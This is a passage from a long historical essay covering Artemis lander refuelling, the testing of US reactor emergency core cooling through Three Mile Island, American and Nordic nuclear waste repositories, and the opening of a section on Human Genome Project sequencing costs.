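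The second lander comes from Blue Origin, the space company founded by Jeff Bezos. NASA will not choose between the two until testing shows which is the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). NASA's two routes to the surface are not fully independent, because Blue Origin's plan also relies on transferring cryogenic propellant in space. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on the launch pad in May 2026. NASA has asked both companies for simpler plans, which might reduce the refuelling needed.

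Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, on its 14th flight, though one engine failed on the way up and SpaceX brought the ship down early (Foust, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, 2026). The next flight lasted 22.5 hours and ended on 14 November, when the launch tower caught the returning ship (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). Catching and reusing ships matters for refuelling because SpaceX could hardly build a new tanker every eight days.

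The transfer between two ships has still not happened. GAO reported in July that it was due in 2026, but a launch calendar now lists it, as *Propellant Transfer Demonstration (Chaser)*, for the first quarter of 2027. One Starship will launch three or four weeks after another, dock with it and transfer more than 10 tonnes of liquid oxygen. This should show whether docking, coupling and pumping work together. But 10 tonnes is perhaps a tenth of one tanker's load, and a single transfer can't show whether a depot will stay cold through months of deliveries.

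The schedule after that is very tight. Before any astronauts land, SpaceX must land a Starship on the Moon without a crew and then refuel another for the crew. Each mission will presumably need its own series of tankers. At 15 launches each, that makes 30 tanker flights by the end of 2028. Starship has flown 15 times since its first test in April 2023. At one launch every eight days, 30 flights would take about eight months, so the plan is possible only if SpaceX reaches that rate soon and has few accidents.

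The Space Review's essay argues that NASA should instead pay for a simple lander like Apollo's. China is taking roughly that approach, aiming to land by 2030 with a lander that needs no refuelling in orbit. The essay's criticism is reasonable if the aim is to land before China, but weaker if the aim is a permanent base, for which Starship's capacity would be a great advantage. The essay also lists catching the ship among the steps SpaceX had yet to attempt, but SpaceX has since done it.

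A failed transfer would be expensive but not fatal, since the tankers and depot carry no people and SpaceX can try again. The danger to astronauts begins when they board the lander in lunar orbit. The inspector general put the accepted risk of losing a crew at 1 in 30 for the whole mission, compared with 1 in 10 for Apollo. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* acknowledges that NASA has no way to rescue the crew if the lander breaks down on the Moon.

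## Emergency cooling in American power reactors, 1966 to 1979

In the late 1960s, American utilities began building nuclear plants several times larger than any they had run. If one of these plants lost its cooling water, public safety would depend on an emergency system that nobody had tested on a nuclear core. The first such test came in December 1978, when dozens of the plants were already producing electricity.

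### Decay heat and the loss of coolant

A power reactor splits uranium atoms, and water carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. (This is also why spent fuel needs cooling after it leaves the reactor.) A common approximation for decay heat is

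*P* / *P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × (*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2))

where *P*₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown, and *T* is the number of seconds it had been running. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. If it shuts down after a year, it still produces about 120 megawatts of heat ten seconds later, 32 after an hour and 14 after a day.

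The water in a reactor is under high pressure and far above its normal boiling point. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water flashes into steam and rushes out, which engineers call a blowdown. The fuel then heats up inside its cladding, thin tubes made mostly of zirconium. Zirconium melts at about 3,600°F (1,980°C), but well below that temperature it reacts with steam. The reaction adds heat, releases hydrogen and makes the tubes brittle. If the tubes shatter, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot get through.

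The emergency core cooling system has to get water to the fuel before this happens. It sprays or floods the core using pumps and pressurised tanks, with spares in case some fail. Engineers designed it for what they considered the worst case, a "double-ended" break, in which the largest pipe snaps in two and water pours out of both ends.

### Design by extrapolation

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) counts 38 construction permits for plants larger than Oyster Creek between 1963 and 1969. Of these, 28 were for plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less.

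The manufacturers relied on "design by extrapolation", scaling up from small plants without first running plants of intermediate size. This had worked for coal-fired stations since the early 1950s, but by the late 1960s it was working less well even for them. One utility executive had hoped that his huge new coal units would run like the old ones, but complained that they did not.

The licensing rules allowed construction to start before every safety question had an answer. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could issue a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and leave the remaining questions for the operating licence. AEC officials knew this was debatable but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly.

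### The Ergen report

Until 1966 the last line of defence was the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor. Experts were confident that the shell of a small plant would hold even if the core melted through its steel vessel. Large plants produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might set off an explosion that broke the shell, or burn through the concrete floor, which engineers nicknamed the "China syndrome".

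According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the AEC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, raised the problem of core meltdown in the summer of 1966. They were reviewing two plants, Dresden III in Illinois and the 916-megawatt Indian Point II, north of New York City. Neither manufacturer had a sure way of dealing with a melted core. Westinghouse offered to put a water-cooled "core catcher" under the reactor vessel at Indian Point, but did not regard it as a proven safeguard. Both companies relied mainly on better emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

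The committee approved both plants and drafted a letter urging the AEC to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find designs that could survive a meltdown if the cooling failed. The AEC's commissioners feared the letter would alarm the public and hurt the industry, so they asked the committee to hold it back. They also set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

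Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and institutions. Ergen warned that such a group might be too optimistic. Even so, the group acknowledged in its October 1967 report that existing knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that the containment would survive a large meltdown. This was the first official public statement of that uncertainty.

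The task force also concluded that existing emergency cooling systems deserved "sufficient reliance". It based this on a set of small laboratory experiments, and the AEC's regulatory staff thought the test data were inadequate. The task force recommended only a small effort on designs that could survive a meltdown, and the AEC's research managers ignored the regulators' requests for more work on them. The regulators kept large reactors out of city centres, but otherwise protecting the public now depended mainly on preventing a meltdown.

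### Why the decisive test was late

The AEC already had an experiment that could help, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). It was to be a small reactor in the Idaho desert, built so that researchers could cause an accident in it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect*, work began in October 1964. The original plan was to break a coolant pipe in the winter of 1968, withhold the emergency water and study the core as it melted.

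In 1967 the AEC changed the aim to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown. This made sense after Ergen's findings, but the redesign almost stopped construction for two years. The researchers now expected their first test with a nuclear core in 1971. By early 1970 they expected it in late 1974, and it took place in late 1978.

Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, blamed the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, for poor management. He had also insisted on strict quality standards for the test reactor, because a faulty part could spoil the results. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* reports that the staff resented this and asked why a short experiment in a remote desert should meet standards meant to protect a submarine crew. The standards were so high that suppliers refused to bid on one of the pumps.

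Money was also short. The AEC's favourite project was the breeder reactor, which would make more nuclear fuel than it used. Spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while breeders took a growing share of the safety budget. Many in Idaho believed that Shaw was taking money from LOFT to pay for breeders, and Walker and Wellock also write that the AEC diverted money from it. Walker's earlier, more detailed account is more cautious. LOFT's budget rose slowly, though inflation and the quality rules raised its costs, and tight funding was perhaps not the main cause of the delay. The cuts more clearly damaged the smaller experiments that supported LOFT, several of which the AEC suspended or ended.

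None of this seemed urgent to the people in charge. Shaw thought that good engineering would prevent accidents, so studying one in detail was a waste of money. The manufacturers broadly agreed. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on the research programme, objected to simulating an instantaneous double-ended break because pipes "don't break that way". The government's budget office asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it was already licensing plants as safe. This reasoning made each new licence an argument against testing the emergency cooling system, even though the licence depended on that system.

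### Semiscale

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a small rig called Semiscale to prepare for LOFT. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break. The researchers reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

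The AEC argued that the Semiscale rig was too poor a model to show whether a real plant would melt, and it had a good case. A commercial reactor has two to four loops of pipe carrying water to and from the core, so if one breaks, water can still arrive through the others. Semiscale had a single loop, which made it easier for the emergency water to miss the core.

But the researchers had known about the single loop when they made their predictions, and the result still surprised them. Engineers were using similar calculations to show that full-size plants were safe. One scientist who worked on the tests felt "pretty sure we can flood the core" of a real reactor but could not say how large the safety margin was. The Semiscale tests seem to be fairly strong evidence that nobody could yet calculate what would happen in a large plant, though only weak evidence that its emergency cooling would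 fail.

Early in 1971, Oak Ridge researchers found that cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Manufacturers said that it would hold as long as it stayed below 2,700°F. The researchers also found that hot fuel rods might swell by more than 100 per cent and block the flow of water, whereas industry tests had put the limit at 60 per cent.

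Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's review of the problem, then learned that the Idaho team had dismantled the Semiscale rig to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs.

### The interim rule and the hearings

The AEC tried to keep the Semiscale results quiet, even from its congressional oversight committee, until the *Washington Post* reported them on 26 May 1971. On 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim rules. After a loss of coolant, the cladding could not exceed 2,300°F (1,260°C), and no more than 1 per cent of it could react with water or steam. In direct response to Semiscale, the rules also required designers to assume that any emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost.

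The rules limited how much heat a reactor could produce. Some plants had to cut their peak power, by an estimated 2 per cent at Indian Point II and 7 or 8 per cent at Turkey Point in Florida. The industry disliked the cuts, but they added some safety margin for a fairly small loss of output while the research continued.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, thought the rules were far too weak. In July 1971 it warned that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. That autumn it argued that the 2,300°F limit was too high and that the computer programs used to model an accident were highly inadequate. It also objected that the rules assumed the core would keep its shape, which was in doubt. Some of the AEC's own scientists privately shared these doubts. William Cottrell, who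 directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff were not sure the limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle.

In January 1972 the AEC began a national hearing that it hoped would settle the emergency cooling question for every plant. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of 18 utilities, and 60 citizens' groups with the Union of Concerned Scientists as their technical arm. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages.

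Manufacturers had been arguing since the late 1960s that their designs had ample margins and that research should concentrate on more realistic accidents. The regulators defended their rules by pointing to the pessimistic assumptions that the largest pipe would break completely and that every fuel rod would be equally hot. Other experiments, including some on core sprays, had also come out as predicted.

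Pessimistic assumptions are a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about how a pipe might break, but they do less to address doubts about the calculations themselves. A computer program that leaves out an important effect can give the wrong answer even if its starting assumptions are cautious. This was the critics' strongest argument, though they had no better evidence about what would happen in a full-size plant.

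The final rule, issued at the end of 1973, lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C), which is still the limit for American plants, and made other small changes. The AEC kept licensing reactors, although LOFT was still five years from its first nuclear test. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, partly because critics objected to one agency both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975.

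### The first nuclear test

On 9 December 1978, operators in Idaho opened two fast valves to simulate a double-ended break in a pipe carrying water into the LOFT reactor. The core had been running at 24.9 megawatts, half its full power. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the computer model had predicted that the temperature would peak at about 1,350°F (730°C) and that cooling water would return within 90 seconds. The measured peak was 960°F (516°C), and the water returned within 44 seconds.

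The emergency system refilled the core, but it started too late to explain the low peak temperature. According to *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979), the cladding reached its highest temperature 5.8 seconds after the break, water had cooled the whole core again by 8 seconds, and the first emergency pump started at 12 seconds. As hotter water reached the break, less could escape through it. The main pumps kept pushing water round the undamaged loop, and the water that could not escape flowed down into the vessel and up through the core.

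The model had not predicted this early rewetting. Idaho National Engineering Laboratory's *Preliminary posttest analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiment L2-2* reports that the peak readings from 24 thermocouples averaged 166°C below the predictions, mainly because the model had miscalculated the flow out of the break. This time the error was on the safe side. But after the researchers corrected the model to reproduce the first test, it failed to predict the same rewetting in the second test, in May 1979.

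Critics said the reactor was too small. In Time, the physicist Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the test meaningless because LOFT had less than 2 per cent of the output of a typical plant. His colleague Robert Pollard compared it to "using a kite to prove a moon rocket". One of the LOFT scientists replied that nobody needs to crash 747s into buildings to test their safety. The AEC had itself made the critics' kind of argument in 1971, when it used Semiscale's small size to explain away a bad result.

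Kendall's figure is correct but somewhat misleading. The temperature of a fuel rod depends largely on how much heat each metre of it produces. LOFT's hottest rods produced 26.4 kilowatts a metre, close to the 25.6 that Leach and Linebarger calculated for a large plant at about 2,300 megawatts of heat. LOFT also had a real nuclear core, five and a half feet long, and an undamaged loop that could still deliver water, so it was a far more representative test than Semiscale.

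Scale still affected how water and steam moved through the vessel and pipes. Leach and Linebarger simulated the full-size Zion plant in Illinois and found that the simulated behaviour closely matched the LOFT measurements. They concluded that the small reactor was a good guide to a large one. The match is encouraging, but the model did not always predict LOFT's own results correctly, and nobody could check the Zion figures by breaking a pipe in the real plant. The first LOFT test was also less demanding in one respect, because the main pumps kept running. In a 1982 test with those pumps switched off, the peak temperature was about 1,480°F, still well below the limit.

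The emergency cooling would therefore probably have worked in a large pipe break, but regulators relied on it for more than a decade before they had evidence of this.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, less than four months after the first LOFT test, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. Decay heat raised the pressure, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose water through it.

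The emergency cooling started automatically and worked. But the operators did not know the valve was open, and misleading instruments convinced them that the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency flow to a trickle. About half of the core had melted by the time experts realised what was happening and got it covered with water again.

The operators' instruments were misleading partly because of where the leak was. The leaking valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the main pipes, and operators judged how full the reactor was by the water level in this tank. When a leak there lowers the pressure, water elsewhere in the system starts to boil and the steam pushes water up into the tank, so the level can rise while the reactor is emptying. Leach and Linebarger describe a LOFT test of such a leak on 31 May 1979, two months after the accident. The gauge showed a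 full tank while there was steam in the pipe leading out of the reactor. The computer models predicted the first part of the test well, but none accurately predicted the pressure later.

For more than a decade, regulators and the industry had assumed that a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of a serious loss of coolant, and their critics had mostly argued about the same kind of accident. Walker and Wellock write that neither the regulators nor the industry had given much attention to a small fault made worse by the operators. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning.

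The containment building held, though Ergen's group had been unable to guarantee that it would. The reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131, and fewer than 20 curies escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. The accident was a single partial meltdown that stopped inside the steel vessel, so it did not show what would happen if molten fuel reached the concrete.

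For several days people feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel at Three Mile Island might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area. Within 24 hours, researchers in Idaho had altered the piping of the Semiscale rig to imitate the damaged plant, and their results helped calm the fears. The NRC then tightened operator training and paid more attention to small leaks, and LOFT's managers moved up their small-break tests. Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* counts 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985, including a re-creation of the Three Mile Island accident. In the last nuclear test, in July 1985, the researchers deliberately melted a bundle of fuel, much as their predecessors had planned to do in 1968.

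## Nuclear waste: a problem deferred since the 1950s

A reactor can run for decades without anywhere to send its used fuel, and American utilities have run theirs this way since the 1950s. They now hold nearly 100,000 tons of it, and the United States has no permanent place to put it. On 22 October 2026, Finland became the first country to license a permanent disposal site for used fuel.

### What spent fuel is and where it has to go

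After a few years in a reactor, uranium fuel can no longer sustain an efficient chain reaction, and the operators remove it. The spent fuel is still mostly uranium, but it also contains plutonium and the radioactive fragments of split atoms, as Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026) explains. Someone who stood beside it without shielding soon after its removal would receive a fatal dose of radiation within minutes.

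How long the danger lasts depends on the half-life, *T*, of each substance in the fuel. After *t* years,

share left = 2^(−*t* / *T*)

Caesium-137, a major source of the waste's radiation in the first few centuries, has a half-life of 30 years, so a thousandth of it remains after 300 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three-quarters of it remains after 10,000 years and about 6 per cent after 100,000.

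A geological repository has to keep this material away from people without anyone looking after it. The main threat is groundwater, which could corrode the containers and carry their contents to the surface. In Finland, the waste company Posiva will put the fuel in canisters of cast iron and copper and lower them into holes lined with bentonite clay, 400 to 450 metres underground. Copper corrodes very slowly in oxygen-free groundwater. The clay swells when wet and blocks the flow of water, and the rock protects both from events at the surface. According to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026), the waste should stay isolated for at least 100,000 years. Nobody can run a test that long, so the safety case relies on shorter experiments, computer models and natural evidence, such as copper that has survived in rock for millions of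 years.

### The salt mine at Lyons

The first American waste problem was the radioactive liquid left over from making plutonium for bombs, which the AEC kept in underground tanks. In 1957 a National Academy of Sciences committee advised the agency that salt beds were the most promising place to dispose of the waste. Salt is dry and watertight, and it flows slowly under pressure, so cracks tend to close. It is also plentiful, cheap to mine and usually found where earthquakes are rare. The committee asked for more research on the remaining uncertainties.

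*An “Atomic Garbage Dump” for Kansas* (Walker, 2006) describes how, between 1965 and 1968, scientists from Oak Ridge lowered canisters of highly radioactive fuel into the floor of a disused salt mine a thousand feet beneath the town of Lyons. The salt withstood 19 months of heat and radiation. In 1970 the scientists reported that they had resolved most of the major technical problems.

By then the AEC was in a hurry, because it had promised Senator Frank Church of Idaho that it would remove the waste stored in his state, and the reactor boom of the 1960s was about to produce much more. On 17 June 1970 it announced that it had tentatively chosen Lyons. That same day, a panel reviewing the idea at the AEC's request was meeting elsewhere in Kansas to discuss what was still unknown about the site.

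William Hambleton, who ran the Kansas Geological Survey, was on the panel. He accepted that the AEC had studied salt thoroughly, but it had not studied the Lyons site. He wanted careful drilling there and better calculations of how heat would spread, because too much heat could crack the rock that kept water out. He also worried that salt might store energy from radiation and release it suddenly. His deputy found it "confusing and disturbing" that the AEC had no plan for removing the waste if the site proved bad.

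Governor Robert Docking feared that once Congress had paid for land and designs, nobody could stop the project. Milton Shaw, who was also in charge of the delayed LOFT reactor, wanted Congress to authorise the full $25 million, partly because a long-term commitment would attract good staff. In August 1971 Congress let the AEC lease land but not buy it, and barred tests there with radioactive material that could not be fully retrieved.

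Meanwhile the American Salt Corporation, which ran a working mine nearby, had learned that the repository would be part of the old mine. The entrances to the two mines were about 1,800 feet apart, and the company's president warned that water could pass from one mine to the other or travel through old oil and gas wells. In 1965 his company had pumped about 170,000 gallons of water into a well to dissolve salt, expecting it to come back up through another well. The water never did, and nobody knew where it had gone. Hambleton compared the site to Swiss cheese. Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas nearly was waste site* reports hundreds of undocumented oil-well holes.

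Water would have been especially harmful because it dissolves salt, so a small leak can widen. Walker writes that the AEC had known about the other mine and the wells but made no concerted effort to study them until the company complained. The experiments in the mine were a good test of what hot, radioactive fuel does to salt, but they could not show whether the salt at Lyons would stay dry. In 1972 the AEC gave up on Lyons and turned to storing waste above ground in concrete and steel.

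### Yucca Mountain

Ten years later, Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which required the Department of Energy to begin taking spent fuel from utilities by 31 January 1998. In return, the utilities' customers would pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. The department was to find two repository sites by comparing candidates on their scientific merits. A 1982 audit, *Department of Energy does not plan to use an abandoned salt mine*, lists the states under consideration as Washington, Nevada, Texas, Mississippi, Utah and Louisiana.

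By 1987 the Department of Energy had narrowed the list to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington, and studying all three was becoming very expensive. That December, Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, and Nevadans still call the law the "Screw Nevada bill".

In 2002 the Secretary of Energy declared Yucca Mountain suitable for a repository. Nevada's governor vetoed the site, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode him. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. By then a Nevadan, Harry Reid, was majority leader of the Senate, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application and closed the office responsible for the repository. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which reproduces a briefing memo for a House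 hearing, attributes this to "policy not technical reasons".

A court ordered the NRC to resume its review in 2013. Two years later, NRC staff found that the design met the safety requirements, including protection of public health for a million years, though the Department of Energy still lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. About 300 formal objections remain unresolved. The Trump administration requested money to revive the project in its 2018, 2019 and 2020 budgets, and Congress refused each time. Yucca Mountain is still the only site where the law allows a repository (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The law caps it at 70,000 metric tons, which is less than the amount of existing fuel.

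### Pools, casks and a bill that nobody votes on

Spent fuel from a reactor first goes into a deep pool of water, which cools it and blocks the radiation. Utilities built these pools for short stays, expecting to send the fuel away for reprocessing, which recovers the plutonium and leftover uranium. Commercial reprocessing collapsed in the 1970s, so utilities packed the pools more tightly, and in the 1980s they began moving older fuel into dry casks. A typical cask is a sealed steel canister inside a thick concrete shell with vents at the top and bottom. Warm air rises out of the top and draws cool air in below, so the cask needs no pumps or fans. This airflow is enough only after the fuel has spent about five years in a pool and produces much less heat.

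Dry casks have worked well. The San Onofre plant in California stopped generating electricity in 2012. Workers have moved more than 1,600 tons of its fuel out of the pools and demolished 52 of the site's 62 structures, according to the Office of Representative Mike Levin's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (2026). The fuel remains on the site, 100 feet from the Pacific.

Without the casks, full pools would eventually have forced reactors to shut down, and utilities would have had a strong reason to demand a repository. Instead, the NRC kept revising its forecast of when a repository would open. In 1984 it was confident that one would open by 2007 to 2009. It changed this to 2025 in 1990, and to "when necessary" in 2010. A court rejected that version in 2012, and the NRC held up final licensing decisions for two years. It then adopted a rule that accounts for what would happen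 if the fuel stayed in storage indefinitely. California took the opposite approach in 1976, when it banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a means of disposal, and the ban is still in force.

The House memo puts the stock of civilian spent fuel at over 99,000 tons, stored at 75 sites in 33 states, while Joule Post gives about 95,000 metric tons. The stock grows by about 2,000 tons a year, so more than half of it has accumulated since the government missed its 1998 deadline. About a quarter of the sites no longer have a working reactor.

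Utilities sued over the missed deadline and won. The government has paid them $12.2 billion for storing fuel that it should have collected. An audit summarised by the Energy Communities Alliance put the remaining liability at $38.6 billion in September 2025, and it could reach $44 billion, according to the House memo.

These are large sums, but they put little pressure on Congress. The government pays the damages from a permanent Treasury account for claims against it, so no member of Congress has to vote for the payments. The old disposal fee of 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity raised about $750 million a year, so the $1.1 billion in damages paid in 2025 comes to about 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Utilities stopped collecting the fee in 2014, after a court ruled that the government could not charge for disposal without a disposal plan. The fund that received the fees holds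 $51 billion, but there is no repository to spend it on.

Waiting has some advantages. Older fuel is cooler and easier to handle, and a later generation might want to reprocess it. But casks need guards, inspections and eventually replacement, while a repository is meant to be safe even if the institutions that built it disappear.

### Is the obstacle technical or political?

Many people in the nuclear industry say that engineers solved waste disposal long ago and politicians blocked it. The NRC staff's findings on Yucca Mountain support this view. So does the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which has buried plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme in a salt bed since 1999. A badly packed drum burst there in 2014 and closed the site for nearly three years, but the salt did not cause the accident. Undark's *Radioactive Real Estate* describes the plant as the world's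 only operating deep repository for nuclear waste, and adds that people in nearby Carlsbad have put up little resistance.

Others argue that consent was always part of the problem. A repository needs a community that will accept it, and the government repeatedly chose a site first and tried to persuade people afterwards. Walker's account of Lyons supports this, since the AEC had lost the support of Kansas's political leaders well before it accepted that the mine was unsuitable. In 1977 Joe Skubitz, the congressman who had fought the Lyons project hardest, proposed a referendum in any state chosen for a repository. In 2012 a presidential commission recommended siting by consent, and bills now before Congress would require state and local agreement.

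The second argument is stronger, partly because the two problems were never really separate. At Lyons, the people whose consent the AEC needed were also the ones who knew about the holes. If it had listened to them in 1970, it would probably have rejected the mine sooner. Nevada's objections to Yucca Mountain were also technical. The design relied on titanium shields to keep dripping water off the waste packages, but workers were not due to install them until shortly before the repository closed, about a century after it opened.

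But it isn't obvious whose consent should count. Most people in Lyons seem to have wanted the repository, and so did the leaders of the county around Yucca Mountain. In both cases the opposition that mattered came from the state.

### Onkalo and Forsmark

Finland and Sweden have no states with that kind of power. They gave the choice to the municipality, and both let it refuse.

In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for the utilities to choose a site by 2000 and begin disposal around 2020. They screened the whole country and investigated four sites in detail. In 1999 Posiva, which the utilities own, proposed Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. The municipal council, which had an absolute veto, voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. Finland had another reason to persist, because a 1994 law stopped one of its power plants from sending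 its spent fuel to Russia.

Sweden applied pressure even earlier, with a 1977 law that prohibited utilities from fuelling new reactors until they had shown how they would deal with the waste safely. The utilities' waste company, SKB, first drilled where the geology looked promising, but local protesters drove it away from several places. In 1992 it started inviting municipalities to take part instead. Two northern ones, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums, and SKB left. The final candidates were Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which both had nuclear plants. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, because its rock was drier and had fewer fractures. The two municipalities had agreed beforehand that whichever one was not chosen would get most of a development package worth up to 2 billion kronor.

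The rock at these sites was good enough, though not necessarily the best in either country. The people nearby already lived with reactors and earned money from them, whereas Nevada has never had a nuclear power plant.

Neither repository has accepted any fuel yet. Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) announced the operating licence for its repository, Onkalo, 22 years after construction began. The Finnish regulator, STUK, had expected to finish its safety review in 2023 but took until August 2026. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. STUK must still inspect the plant before it starts, and Posiva has given no start date (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). In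 November the company was still rehearsing with an empty transport cask (World Nuclear News, *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant*, 2026). Onkalo may take up to 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel, only about as much as American reactors produce in three years.

Sweden's repository at Forsmark is well behind. In 2018 a Swedish court advised the government that doubts remained about how the copper canisters would corrode. The government approved the repository anyway in January 2022, and work above ground began in January 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *Sweden's SKB awards early contract for repository construction* reported in June 2025 that SKB could not start excavating until the Swedish regulator had approved its safety analysis, and that excavation would then take just over eight years. SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository* puts the first disposal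 in the 2030s and completion in the 2080s.

The United States is now trying a version of the Nordic approach. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer for "innovation campuses", which would combine waste disposal with more attractive work such as enriching uranium and making fuel. Six states have signed agreements to keep talking, including Idaho, from which the AEC promised in 1970 to remove its waste.

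## The Human Genome Project: a bet that sequencing would become cheap, 1990 to 2003

The Human Genome Project set out to sequence human DNA, meaning to read its roughly 3 billion chemical letters (bases) in order. It officially began on 1 October 1990, with an American budget of about $3 billion over 15 years. Biologists already knew how to sequence DNA, but at 1990 prices the whole budget would have paid for about a tenth of the genome. The critical subproblem was therefore the price, and the planners bet that it would keep falling, much as AI companies now bet that their tools will keep improving.

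### The price of a base

*The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology* puts the cost of sequencing at about $10 a base when the project started. The US National Science Foundation's *A chart showing the change in DNA sequencing costs* gives the same figure but dates it to 1986. Planners budgeted for about $1 a base, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2015), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that ran much of the American work. Even $1 was too much, because the same budget had to pay for maps, other species' genomes and research on ethics.

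| | Cost per base | Cost of 3 billion bases |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start | $10 | $30 billion |
| Assumed in the budget | $1 | $3 billion |
| Target in the 1990 plan | $0.50 | $1.5 billion |
| Later target | $0.25 | $750 million |
| Reached by November 2002 | $0.09 | $270 million |

The last two prices come from Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003), in *The Human Genome Project*, and are for finished sequence, which has to be very accurate. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, say the price fell by at least five orders of magnitude, but a fall from $10 to 9 cents is only about two.

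If the $10 price does belong to 1990, it fell by about a third a year. At a steady rate, the cost of sequencing the whole genome *t* years after 1990 would have been

$30 billion × 0.675^*t*

This comes to $4.2 billion in 1995 and $0.9 billion in 1999, so it made sense to do most of the sequencing late. But the planners could not just wait, because much of the improvement would come from laboratories they were paying.

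Speed was as big a problem as price. In the mid-1980s the best-equipped laboratories could read about 1,000 bases a day, so one laboratory would have needed more than 8,000 years to read the genome once. The biologist David Baltimore estimated that the project would take a century. *Notes from a Revolution*, written for Issues in Science and Technology by three former managers of the Department of Energy's part of the project, says his estimate would have been about right if the technology had not improved.

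There was some evidence that sequencing would become cheaper. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the first five-year plan from NIH and the U.S. Department of Energy, noted that almost every technique in the field had improved in the previous two years. Many biologists still opposed the project. Martin Rechsteiner of the University of Utah urged colleagues to protest against "a waste of national resources". Others feared for their own grants, or thought most of the sequence would be meaningless.

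### Maps first, sequencing later

The 1990 plan called for only 10 million bases of human sequence in the first five years, about 0.3 per cent of the genome. Most of the early work went into maps, which mark landmarks along the chromosomes and show where a short piece of sequence belongs. The planners wanted a landmark roughly every 100,000 bases.

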